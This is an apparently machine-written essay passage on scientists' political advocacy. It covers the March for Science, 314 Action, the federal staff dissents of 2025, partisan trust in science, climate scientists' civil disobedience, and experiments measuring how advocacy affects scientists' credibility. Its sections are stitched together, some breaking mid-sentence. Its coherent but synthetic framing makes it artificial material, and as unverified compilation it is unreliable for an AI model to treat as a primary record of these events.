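Rush Holt, the physicist who headed AAAS, insisted that the event should be nonpartisan, but he had spent 16 years in Congress as a Democrat. The societies had good reason to worry about research budgets, and their members would have noticed if they had stayed away. By joining, though, they lent their names to an event whose slogans and partners they did not control.

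### Motta's survey

The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed an online panel three days before the March for Science and again two days after it (*The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, 2018). Liberals' views of scientists improved and conservatives' views got worse. For example, conservatives became more likely to agree that scientists care less about solving important problems than about personal gain. Views of scientific research itself hardly changed.

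Motta later gave more detail in Scientific American's *New Activism by Scientists Can Lead to Partisan Backlash* (2020). He questioned the same 350 people twice, and the gap between liberals and conservatives grew by 11%. Because the respondents were the same, the change cannot come from a different mix of people. But everyone lived through the same week of news, so he had no comparison group that the march had not reached. He also stopped measuring after two days, when coverage of the march was still fresh. The survey is reasonable evidence of an immediate reaction, but it doesn't show whether the reaction lasted.

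The public was divided about the march too. In a survey the following month, 44% of Americans expected the protests to increase support for science, 44% expected no difference and 7% expected harm. *Americans divided on whether recent science protests will benefit scientists' causes* (2017) reports that 61% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans expected an increase.

The organization behind the march soon weakened. In October 2017, current and former volunteers accused its leaders of secrecy, and the New York group broke away, Scientific American reported. Motta still thought the march had been useful because it left a network that organized letters to elected officials.

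### 314 Action

314 Action, the partner that *Reason* had noticed, is named after the first digits of pi. Shaughnessy Naughton, a chemist, founded it to help scientists win elections. Its political action committee, which raises money and spends it on campaigns, backs Democrats. In 2018 the committee spent more than $2 million and endorsed 22 candidates for federal office. E&E News listed seven winners, all Democrats, although one of them, the dentist Jeff Van Drew, became a Republican about a year later.

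The group has since grown a great deal. 314 Action (2025) counted 248 "Democratic scientists" it had helped to elect or reelect in 2024, most of them to state and local offices. It also announced a $1 million campaign on an issue with no particular connection to science, supporting the California redistricting that Democrats had designed to take House seats from Republicans.

314 Action spent more than $22 million on the 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *The Blue Tsunami Swept Doctors and Scientists Into Office* (2026) quotes a report that 14 of the group's 17 House candidates won. Knurick (2026), in *The STEM Swing*, counts these victories as part of a swing toward science. But Democrats took both chambers of Congress that week, and a strong year for the party would have helped its candidates whatever their profession. Motta found that in earlier elections, scientists funded by 314 Action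 were more likely to win, though this may be partly because the group chose candidates who already had a good chance.

The group also uses the word "scientist" broadly. Most of its best-known winners are doctors. *Six STEM Candidates on Frontlines of Taking Back The House* (Giagnorio, 2026) includes a former state representative, described as a first responder, in its list of candidates with scientific or technical backgrounds. Some of the new members of Congress do have research backgrounds. *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (Kim, 2026), a Korean report based on the New York Times, mentions Daniel Biss, who has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT, and the biologist Jasmine Clark. The only Republican it names is John Cowan, a neurosurgeon who studied physics as an undergraduate.

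314 Action has never hidden its allegiance, so it is not a stealth advocate, but its message is still a problem for scientific societies that want to work with both parties. Giagnorio promised that a Democratic Congress would have a "pro-science majority". That wording excludes Republicans who value research from the pro-science side.

### Rallies and staff dissents in 2025

Trump's second administration dismissed thousands of federal workers and canceled many research grants in its first months. On March 7, 2025, a new group called Stand Up for Science held rallies in Washington and more than 30 other American cities. Young researchers had organized them in about a month. The rallies were smaller than the 2017 march, but they opposed cuts that had already begun.

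Government scientists then protested too. On June 9 more than 300 NIH employees sent their director, Jay Bhattacharya, the Bethesda Declaration, which accused the agency of ending grants for political reasons and wasting public money. Some signed by name and many anonymously. They modeled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, his own dissent from pandemic policy in 2020. Bhattacharya said the Bethesda Declaration contained misconceptions but that respectful dissent was productive. The agency did not immediately punish the signers, but that November it put one of the organizers, Jenna Norton, on leave.

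The EPA reacted much more harshly. Its employees published a similar declaration on June 30, and within days the agency had put about 140 of them on leave while it investigated. It accused them of undermining the administration's agenda and began firing some of them in late August. Staff at NASA and the National Science Foundation issued their own protests in July, and many signers withheld their names.

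The employees who gave their names risked their jobs and knew the programs from the inside, as the Oak Ridge researchers had when they testified about reactor cladding. Their signatures are therefore stronger evidence than those on the union's 2004 statement. They may well have shared the marchers' political leanings, but they complained about specific decisions to the officials responsible, and another official could check whether the complaints were true.

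### Trust by party and scientists' own politics

The General Social Survey, which began in 1972, measures how much confidence Americans have in the leaders of the scientific community. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found in 2012 that conservatives had the most trust in science in the survey's early years and the least in 2010. In 2018, 51% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence. By 2021 the figures were 64% and 34%. The survey had moved mostly online by then, so the two years are not perfectly comparable.

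The Pew Research Center asks a broader question, whether people have at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest:

| Pew survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 91% | 85% |
| October 2023 | 86% | 61% |
| October 2024 | 88% | 66% |

The figures for each party include independents who lean toward it. About two-thirds of Republicans still had confidence in scientists in 2024, so the parties disagree less about trusting scientists than campaign rhetoric suggests. They differ more over scientists' role in politics. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

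Scientists themselves are much more Democratic than the public. When Pew surveyed AAAS members in 2009, 55% called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans. In a 2022 study of federal records of political donations, Alexander Kaurov, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues found that Republicans had received less than 10% of scientists' donations in recent years, compared with a much more even split before 2000. Donors are a minority and probably more partisan than their colleagues, so opinion among all scientists is likely to be less one-sided, but Republicans who suspect that most politically active scientists vote Democratic are right.

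### Whether organizations or politicians moved first

One account is that science organizations chose a side and lost conservatives' trust as a result. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, takes the strongest version of this view. Its *Hair-Trigger Alerts*, written by a defense lobbyist under a pseudonym, calls the Union of Concerned Scientists a fraud that anyone with $35 can join, and reports that one man enrolled his dog. The other account is that Republican politicians attacked research first and left scientists little choice. Kaurov and his colleagues favor this account, arguing that the party's attitude to science changed more than scientists did. One of those colleagues, Oreskes, co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt* and is hardly a neutral judge of Republicans.

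The alleged censorship at the EPA came before the union's statement, and the cuts of 2025 came before the rallies. But this order does not settle which side started the conflict, because the union had been fighting Republican presidents over missile defense since Nixon. Republicans could reasonably say that it had taken sides long before Bush was elected.

A better test is how an organization behaves when Democrats are in power. If the union cared about political interference, it should have objected to it under Obama too, and to some extent it did. In 2015 it published a survey of scientists at four federal agencies, many of whom complained that political interests carried too much weight. 314 Action cannot pass this test because it was set up to elect Democrats.

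If Republican attacks on research drove scientists to vote against the party, those in the fields it targeted, such as climate science, should have shifted earlier or further than those in other fields. Kaurov and his colleagues found the same tilt toward Democrats in donations from scientists in the energy industry, many of whom had little to fear from Republicans. That points toward a third explanation. Americans with advanced degrees have moved toward the Democrats, and scientists may have moved with them. Comparing scientists with lawyers or architects of the same age and education would show how much of the shift is specific to scientists.

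Existing trends give only limited support to the idea that scientists' campaigning reduced public trust in them. Conservatives' trust was already declining before 2004. Three years after the march, 85% of Republicans still had confidence in scientists, though that was at the start of the pandemic, when people may have been unusually willing to rely on them. The steepest fall came over the next two years, during bitter arguments about masks, vaccines and closed schools. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the same period, in 2020, but the endorsement reached far fewer people than the pandemic rules did. The ideal evidence would be a survey that followed Republicans for years and compared those who had noticed scientists' campaigns with similar people who had not.

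The second account fits the union's 2004 statement fairly well, since several of the statement's charges were sound. But it does not explain why the head of the Federation of American Scientists went on to speak for Kerry's campaign, or why a group that promotes scientists in politics would spend money on California's district boundaries. Politicians gave scientists good reasons to protest, but scientists had some choice about how to do it. Science Debate, for example, had questioned both parties without endorsing either.

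## Climate scientists' civil disobedience and the policy-neutral norm

Most of the scientists who protested against the Bush and Trump administrations stayed within the law. A smaller number, many of them climate researchers, have turned to civil disobedience, which is deliberate, public and usually non-violent lawbreaking intended to change a policy or law. This conflicts with the policy-neutral norm, which expects scientists to report evidence and options without recommending a choice. Petitions had already strained the norm, but scientists who block the door of a bank go further by trying to force the choice they recommend.

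### From testimony to arrest

James Hansen, whose 1988 testimony had made warming a national issue, was among the first climate scientists to commit civil disobedience. In September 2008 he gave evidence in an English court for six Greenpeace activists who had damaged the chimney of the Kingsnorth coal power station. They argued that they had acted to prevent worse damage from climate change, and the jury acquitted them. In June 2009 police in West Virginia arrested Hansen at a protest against mountaintop removal, a method of mining coal by blasting away summits. Police arrested him outside the White House in 2010, again over mountaintop removal, and in 2011 and 2013 at protests urging President Obama to reject the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

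Hansen ran a NASA institute throughout these years, and the agency did not dismiss him. He retired in April 2013, partly to support lawsuits against the government. He was 68 and had a secure reputation when he was first arrested, so he risked much less than a researcher starting a career.

Hansen had joined other people's campaigns, but Scientist Rebellion, which began its protests in 2021, organized scientists to break the law as a group. According to an interview published by Resilience, its founders were two physicists based in Britain, Mike Lynch-White and Tim Hewlett, who thought scientists should take some of the same risks as other climate activists. The group called for rapid cuts in emissions and for "degrowth", a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries. In 2021 it leaked part of a draft IPCC report. By its own count, more than 1,000 scientists in 25 countries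 took part in civil disobedience around April 7, 2022. Members also pasted scientific papers on public buildings, blocked roads and occupied private jet terminals (Fossen 2025, *Academic activism and the climate crisis*).

That same week Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and three other people chained themselves to the entrance of a JPMorgan Chase building in Los Angeles. They wanted the bank to stop financing new fossil fuel projects. Police arrested all four, but Kalmus kept his job.

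### The protest at the American Geophysical Union

Rose Abramoff, who studied soil carbon at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, lost her job. In April 2022 she chained herself to the White House fence to demand that President Biden declare a climate emergency. The laboratory told her to make it clearer that she was acting on her own behalf. On November 10 police arrested her and Kalmus at Charlotte's airport during a campaign against private jets. It was her third arrest, according to WUNC's *For her climate protests (and arrests), a scientist loses her job* (2023).

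In December the two interrupted a session at the American Geophysical Union's annual meeting in Chicago, before an audience of more than 1,000. They held up a banner that read "Out of the lab & into the streets" and urged their colleagues to act. Staff led them off the stage in less than 30 seconds, Common Dreams reported. The union, which had endorsed the March for Science five years earlier, expelled them from the meeting, withdrew their research from the program and opened an ethics investigation. Oak Ridge fired Abramoff on January 3, 2023, saying she had misused government resources on a work trip and broken its code of conduct.

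Neither institution handled the case very clearly. HEATED's *What really happened at AGU?* points out that the union's own policy listed withdrawal of research as a penalty to be imposed after an investigation, and the investigation had hardly begun. Accounts also differ on who alerted the laboratory. A letter from Senator Markey's office cited reports that the union had complained to both scientists' employers, but a source told HEATED that the tip came from one of Abramoff's colleagues.

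Oak Ridge had a better case than the union. It had warned Abramoff once and had not fired her after the airport arrest, which suggests that it objected mainly to her protesting on a trip it was paying for. But a private warning would have protected the laboratory's money almost as well, and dismissal was a severe penalty for a half-minute protest on stage. Some scientists who disliked the union's response also disliked the protest. Mika Tosca, the climate scientist who was about to moderate the session, supported disruptive activism but complained that the media had ignored her panel.

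A letter to the American Geophysical Union drew 2,385 signatures, according to Carleton University's *Climate Commons stands in solidarity with Dr Rose Abramoff*. The union restored the two scientists' research after its ethics committee heard from them, according to Sierra Club's *Meet Rose Abramoff, Climate Scientist Turned Climate Activist*. At the next annual meeting, it let them lead a discussion of its relations with the oil industry. Kalmus took a vacation day to attend. He said his employer had told him he could not also present his research there, according to Inside Climate News' *Will the American Geophysical Union Cut All Ties With the Fossil Fuel Industry?*

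That discussion raised a question about the union's own neutrality. In 2016 its board voted to keep accepting money from ExxonMobil, including $35,000 for a student breakfast. Kalmus argued that taking the money lent the company legitimacy. By 2023 the union had sold its fossil fuel investments, so it too had changed its view of what a neutral society could do.

### The case for breaking the law

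The best-known defense of such protests is a short article of August 2022 by Capstick, Thierry and colleagues, *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*. All six authors had taken part in or supported groups that break the law to press for climate action, which they disclosed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Decades of scientific warnings have not produced adequate action.
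2. Civil disobedience can help to produce it.
3. Scientists who take part show that they believe their own warnings, and the public trusts them.
4. Neither ethics nor the duties of a scientist rule out peaceful disobedience as a last resort.
5. Scientists are therefore justified in taking part.

**Have the warnings failed?** Capstick and colleagues wrote that the world was heading for 3.2°C of warming. But the warnings did help bring about the Paris Agreement of 2015 and many national targets, and projected warming has fallen since then. Scientists who spoke to Messling, Lu and van Eck for *Advocacy* (2025), a study of climate researchers' views, also raised the possibility that officials may understand a warning well and still reject the policy that a scientist thinks obvious. Fossen replies that governments promised in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C, so nobody can say that they considered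 the danger and chose to accept it. He blames much of the shortfall on lobbying and disinformation by the fossil fuel industry.

Fossen is right about the promise, but a government can want to meet a target and still resist the taxes needed to reach it. Scientists also had not tried everything else. Lawsuits, elections and lawful protest were still available, and Hansen left NASA partly to pursue lawsuits. Whether disobedience was a last resort depends on how long someone thinks it is safe to wait for slower methods.

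Capstick and colleagues cite the British Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency, which followed Extinction Rebellion's blockades of London in April 2019, as evidence that civil disobedience can work. The declaration was not binding, and Parliament was also under pressure from school strikes and scientific reports at the time. Their better evidence is an analysis of campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world, which found that disobedience improved the chances of success beyond what other tactics achieved. But campaigners may prefer to blockade projects that are already in trouble, and stopping one pipeline is easier than changing a country's energy supply.

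In *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics*, Racimo and colleagues (2022) add the examples of the women's suffrage and civil rights movements. Those movements wanted legal rights that a legislature or court could grant. Cutting emissions takes decades of decisions by many governments, so the examples are encouraging but not closely comparable.

People who risk jail for a belief are probably sincere, but arrests do nothing to remove the suspicion that scientists would sound the alarm whatever the evidence showed. They may even strengthen it, because devoted campaigners get arrested too. Capstick and colleagues answer that studies of advocacy have found little damage to scientists' credibility. But advocacy is milder than lawbreaking, and experiments on civil disobedience have given mixed results.

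Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, argued in 2024 that it is risky for climate scientists to become activists. Varsity reported that he thinks researchers should have no vested interest in what they find, and that he accused some activists of pretending to be scientists. He accepted that scientists may hold public positions, but worried that mixing research with campaigning would damage the credibility of the whole field.

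In *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism* (2024), a reply to Büntgen, van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe argued that activism does not necessarily bias research. Another reply, *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (2025), criticized him for defining neither "science" nor "activism". That is a serious gap, because his case looks much stronger against a researcher who adjusts results to suit a campaign than against one who publishes careful work and joins road blockades outside work.

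The philosopher Bas van der Vossen makes the worry more precise. Psychologists have found that people reason less fairly about causes they identify with, and he concludes that academics who study political questions have some duty to stay out of politics altogether. Fossen replies that scholars who stay in the university can also be biased, and that scholars can guard against bias. This shows that van der Vossen's remedy is too broad, but activism could still add bias, and speeches don't get the kind of peer review that may catch a slanted paper.

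Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that scientists may take part. Capstick and colleagues acknowledge that the risks vary greatly with people's circumstances, and a researcher on a temporary visa could agree with everything they say and still sensibly decline to take part.

### Value-free science

Capstick and colleagues also argue that science can never speak to society without values, so critics are asking for a neutrality that does not exist. Their argument draws on an older philosophical dispute about the ideal of value-free science. Under that ideal, researchers may choose subjects they care about and refuse to do cruel experiments, but their moral and political values should not affect whether they accept a claim as true.

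The philosopher Heather Douglas rejected this ideal in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. Evidence never makes a claim completely certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it. Douglas argued that when a mistake could hurt people, the decision should depend partly on how bad the mistake would be.

Suppose an engineer must decide whether to tell a town that its dam is unsafe. A needless evacuation does 1 unit of harm, and a collapse without warning does 9. If *p* is the probability that the dam will collapse, the expected harm is 9*p* from silence and 1 − *p* from a warning. The engineer should warn the town if 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 10%. An engineer who thought the two mistakes equally bad would wait until *p* passed 50%. If both engineers put the probability at 30%, only the first would issue a warning,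 because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

Defenders of the ideal, such as the philosopher Gregor Betz, reply that scientists can hedge. The engineer can report a 30% chance of collapse and let the town decide what to do. Critics usually answer that the engineer must already have decided which measurements and which model were good enough to produce the 30%. That seems correct, though a hedged report still depends much less on the engineer's values than a simple "safe" or "unsafe" does.

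Scientists can accept Douglas's argument without committing to advocacy. The argument is about how sure they should be before they assert something. Whether the town should rebuild the dam or move the houses is a separate question, which depends on money and on how attached people are to their homes. Douglas also limited the role of values. Scientists may require more or less evidence because of their values, but they may not use values in place of evidence, so they must not accept a claim because it would help a good cause.

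The claim that no science is value-free is therefore a reply to critics who say activism spoils something pure, but it is not a reason for scientists to protest. Rejecting Douglas's argument would not prove the critics right either, because a researcher could keep all values out of the laboratory and still commit civil disobedience outside work.

In October 2024, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt suggested on RealClimate that it would be more honest for people who dislike a scientist's advocacy to say which of the scientist's values they reject than to complain that the scientist advocated anything. This is good advice for someone who opposes a carbon tax, but it is less useful to a colleague who shares the scientist's values and fears that the advocacy will make the public trust the whole field less.

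Fossen's positive reason for academics to protest starts from the historian Naomi Oreskes's picture of the scientist as a sentinel, who has a duty to warn society of dangers that only research can reveal. A sentinel needs people to listen, and Fossen argues that industry has made it much harder for climate scientists to get a hearing. Other academics should therefore help them get one, and protest is one way to do it. On this view, an expert on Kant can protest as an academic without claiming special knowledge of the climate.

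Critics object that academics who protest as academics claim more say than other citizens. Fossen replies that they are drawing attention to their colleagues' findings, not claiming better political judgment. But few people who see a philosopher in a white coat will make that distinction. Fossen, who has joined Scientist Rebellion's protests, declined to wear one, though he now thinks he may have been too cautious. He also says his argument does not automatically extend to other causes, such as nuclear weapons.

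### What climate scientists say

Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 people, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain, for an average of 70 minutes each. Of these, 41 were natural scientists who studied the climate and six worked mainly on communicating it. The researchers sorted the interviewees' reasons into four groups:

| | Integrity of science | Scientists' role in society |
|---|---|---|
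| Reasons to avoid advocacy | It may bias research, or seem to | Scientists may claim authority outside their expertise |
| Reasons to engage in it | Someone must correct false claims about the evidence | Experts and citizens have a duty to warn of harm |

Many interviewees gave reasons from both rows. Some said they could not step out of their role even when they tried, because journalists wanted their opinions only as scientists. Others had found that staying silent did not protect them, since people took it as support for the other side. Several feared their colleagues' disapproval more than the public's. Younger scientists often wanted to do more but planned to wait until they had established their reputations.

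The study appeared in 2025, but its interviews took place between April and August 2018, before Extinction Rebellion's first blockades. The interviews therefore show why scientists worried about advocacy in general, but show little about how they judged the arrests that followed. The researchers also recruited some participants through others, so the study cannot show how common each opinion was.

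*Actions speak louder than words*, a later survey of scientists, reports that 29% of respondents had engaged in climate advocacy, 23% had joined a legal protest and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience. Scientists who protest were probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true shares are likely lower.

### White coats and checked placards

*Scientists as activists* (Finnerty, 2026) describes Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a British network of about 400 people. Samuel Finnerty, a psychologist at Lancaster University, did formal fieldwork from March 2022 to April 2023, taking notes and filming at four main events, and also drew on interviews. He was a member of the group, which got him into planning meetings that an outsider would not have seen, but he openly sympathized with it. He studied only one organization and did not measure how the public reacted to it.

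The members' main device was the white laboratory coat, which made them easy to recognize and drew attention. In April 2022 some members glued themselves to the windows of Britain's business department to protest against new oil and gas projects. Finnerty reports that they got more press coverage than a larger blockade by other activists at Shell's headquarters. The coats also seemed at first to protect them from the police, who carried scientists out of the road in 2019 without arresting them. But police made their first mass arrest of scientists at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, and they arrested eight or nine at the business department.

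Finnerty hesitated to wear one of the coats because he was a social scientist and thought it exaggerated the authority of science. Another member told him, "Yes, it's scientism, but it's scientism for good." Some sociologists and anthropologists said the coats had put them off joining. The coats also led strangers to expect expertise that the wearer did not have. At a march in 2023, a man who was live-streaming asked Finnerty about ancient woodland because of a statistic on his placard, and Finnerty had to explain that colleagues had prepared it.

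The group had rules and habits to protect its standing. Members needed at least a master's degree in a natural or social science. They prepared placards together, checked the figures and passed questions to colleagues who knew the subject. For the protest at the business department, they considered throwing paint but decided to paste up peer-reviewed papers instead, because paint might not suit the image of a scientist. Nobody had to risk arrest, and Finnerty chose to film.

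These precautions reduced the risk of factual mistakes but did less to make the group look impartial. The *Daily Mail* published a photograph of the members and called them "activists in lab coats" without mentioning their qualifications.

### Demands that go beyond the evidence

One interviewee told Finnerty that activists often ask scientists for the most hard-hitting fact or the best slogan, and that scientists are reluctant to supply either. The slogan at the business department, "New Oil and Gas = Death", was a compromise the group considered striking and accurate. There is good evidence that burning all the oil and gas from existing and planned projects would push warming past the targets agreed in Paris. Whether Britain should refuse new licenses also depends on how much other countries would produce instead and who would lose their jobs, so the papers on the windows could not settle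 the question.

Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025. In 2018 the IPCC found that the world would need to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050 to limit warming to 1.5°C. A campaigner could argue that rich countries should move first because they have emitted the most, but that is a claim about fairness. Extinction Rebellion also took little account of how fast a country can replace its cars and boilers. Scientist Rebellion's demand for degrowth goes further. Economists disagree about whether rich countries can cut emissions fast enough while their economies grow, and a specialist in soil carbon has no particular authority on the question.

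Some of the activists' statements about the climate also go too far. Kalmus told the audience in Chicago, "Our science is showing that the planet is dying." In *Wildfires are raging and the world has junked 45 climate pledges*, McGuire (2026) calls on every scientist to speak out and warns that there will be "no research grants on a dead planet". The IPCC expects more deadly heat, lost species and flooded coasts, but not a dead planet. People may take the phrase as a forecast because McGuire is an emeritus professor of climate hazards, though most would recognize it as a slogan if a student shouted it.

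Fossen advises academics to avoid pressing for very specific policies and to choose targets that represent the wider failure to act, such as fossil fuel subsidies or private jets. That way, they avoid claiming that scientific findings establish which tax or date is right. But private jets produce only a small share of the world's emissions, so the case against them is mostly about fairness, and scientists are no better qualified than anyone else to judge what is fair.

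## What experiments and surveys show about the cost of advocacy

Capstick and colleagues argued in 2022 that studies of advocacy had found little damage to scientists' credibility, while Ulf Büntgen worried in 2024 that activism could harm the credibility of climate science. To test such claims experimentally, researchers usually write several versions of a text about a scientist, include a political position in only some of them, and randomly assign each participant one version to read. If one group then trusts the scientist much less than another, the text is probably the reason. Motta's survey on the March for Science had no such comparison group.

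Many of these researchers report their results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If the standard deviation is 2 points and one scientist's average rating is 1 point lower than another's, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. Suppose one person rates the first scientist and a different person rates the second. The scientist with the higher average would get the higher of these two ratings about 56% of the time if *d* is 0.2 and 64% if it is 0.5, compared with 50% for either scientist if *d* is 0. Even with a medium effect, then, the other scientist often gets the higher rating.

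### What people say they want

Thürmer and colleagues report that in the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues, 54% of people supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it. Support varies with the question asked. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies, but in another American survey, only 51% agreed that scientists should take an active part in policy debates.

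The 68-country survey also found that Americans who wanted scientists to engage in public life were mostly those who already trusted science. Elsewhere the link was weaker or reversed. American scientists who campaign may therefore please people whose trust they already have. A general question also cannot show how people will react to a real proposal, because those who want scientists to speak up may expect to agree with them.

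### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the experiment that started this line of research, and they published it in 2017. They showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The post varied across six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. In the mildest version, Wilson described new evidence. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, or argued for lower emissions from coal plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, one of the researchers wrote in The Conversation. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not fall.

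The study tested only mild advocacy. Participants saw Wilson's post but not the interview. None of his statements was openly partisan, and participants rated all of them as more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did even when he only described evidence, so keeping quiet about policy would not have won them over. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who welcomed the study, warned his colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

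The nuclear result suggested that controversial proposals might be the problem. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,453 American adults in late 2015. Participants read part of a newspaper article in which Wilson, now an expert on whichever subject they were given, described a danger. In some versions he added a mild proposal, and in others a controversial one. The table shows how each type of proposal changed his credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with the version without a proposal. The figures come from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which fixed errors in the data without changing the conclusions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

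| Danger | Mild proposal | Change | Controversial proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory flu shots | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Limits on medicinal use | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28* | Limits on coastal building | +0.26* |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30* | Binding regulation | −0.01 |

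The loss over flu shots has a *d* of about 0.27. Participants considered the climate regulation almost as controversial (3.51 versus 3.64 on a five-point scale), yet Wilson suffered no loss over it, so controversy alone does not explain the effect. Beall and colleagues suggest that compulsory flu shots felt more personal because they would affect everyone's body, while few people plan to build on the coast.

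Participants found Wilson more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less credible if they thought he wanted to promote himself. Thinking that his political views motivated him made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the other motives participants attributed to him. The researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, so participants who already found Wilson credible may have credited him with good motives for that reason.

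Advocacy slightly raised a scientist's credibility in the Dutch experiment on garden tiles. In January 2025, van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 people either the neutral text or the one urging them to remove their tiles, with either a chart or a photograph. They had predicted no difference. The scientist's average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in all four groups. He scored higher as an advocate only when the researchers combined the chart and photograph groups for each text, and their figures imply an effect size (*d*) of about 0.18. Advocacy most clearly increased how sensitive he seemed.

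The advocating text was also more personal. The professor mentioned removing the tiles from his own garden, so some of his gain may have come from following his own advice. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) tested personal style without policy advice. They showed 882 Americans blog posts in which a fictional climate scientist expressed hope or fear, or described a heat wave that had closed his children's school. Neither the feelings nor the story significantly reduced his credibility.

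Hardly anyone in the Netherlands objects to greener gardens, so the tile experiment was also an easy test. Even so, people who cared little about climate change tended to trust the advocate slightly less than the neutral professor, while those who cared a lot trusted him slightly more. Reading the advocate's text did not make people feel more called upon to change their own gardens.

### Taking a party's side

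The texts used in the experiments above did not mention political parties. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured what people thought of the journal after learning about the endorsement. In July and August 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults, gave half a summary of the endorsement, and told the other half about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

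Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* much lower, by 0.85 standard deviations for being well informed and 0.63 for being unbiased. Biden supporters rated the journal 0.11 higher for being well informed, and their rating of its impartiality did not change significantly.

Participants could then ask for articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement. This is better evidence of distrust than a survey rating, which has no consequences for the person giving it, because these people turned down health information just as the Delta variant was spreading.

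Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists generally, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower on being well informed and 0.16 lower on being unbiased. This is spillover, a change in trust in a whole profession caused by the conduct of one member or organization. *Nature*'s endorsement did not measurably change either side's view of how the two candidates would handle the pandemic or use science.

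Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone reacted two to three times as strongly as those who were sure it had. This suggests they were revising their opinion of the journal because they had learned something new. If the text had merely put them in a partisan mood, their expectations should have made little difference.

Zhang had found similar effects in a smaller pilot study in May 2021, though a replication by other researchers would be more convincing. Nobody questioned the participants again, so the distrust may have faded within days. The experiment also does not show how much damage the endorsement did in 2020, when many voters probably never heard of it. The summary included the journal's criticism of Trump, which may have caused some of the effect by itself. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*,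 a plain-language account of the work, Zhang concludes that scientists can still argue for policies but that endorsing a candidate may be "one step too far".

Scientists can also reveal their politics without endorsing anyone. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found that 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side at least once between 2016 and 2022 on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. They also showed 1,700 Americans made-up academic profiles with posts based on real ones. Participants rated each academic's credibility from 1 to 10, according to the University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds*.

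| Academic's posts | Credibility compared with a neutral academic | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people showed the same pattern. Democrats trusted Democratic academics about as much as neutral ones and trusted Republican academics less. Republicans generally favored moderate Republicans, and they trusted strong Republicans more than they trusted Democrats. Staying neutral is therefore good advice for a scientist who needs both parties to listen. A Democratic scientist whose audience is mostly Democratic loses very little by taking sides, and may never notice that other listeners have gone.

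Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, who help decide which experts the public hears from. The journalists rated Republican academics 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic academics 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could have been due to chance. Much of the sample was liberal, and the conservative journalists had a comparable bias in the other direction. A left-leaning scientists' organization could keep getting news coverage while conservative readers stop believing it.

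### Marches, blockades and arrests

Two groups of researchers recently studied scientists who protest, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In one version, only ordinary citizens were involved. In the others, an environmental scientist called Dr. Alex Fraser either endorsed the protest without taking part or joined it.

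Fraser did not seem to lose credibility by joining a protest, but the evidence is weak. Participants had to read about him before they could rate him, so the researchers compared joining a protest with endorsing one and had no version in which he did neither. The Bayes factor in favor of no difference was 1.85, meaning the data fit that hypothesis only 1.85 times as well as the hypothesis that there was a difference.

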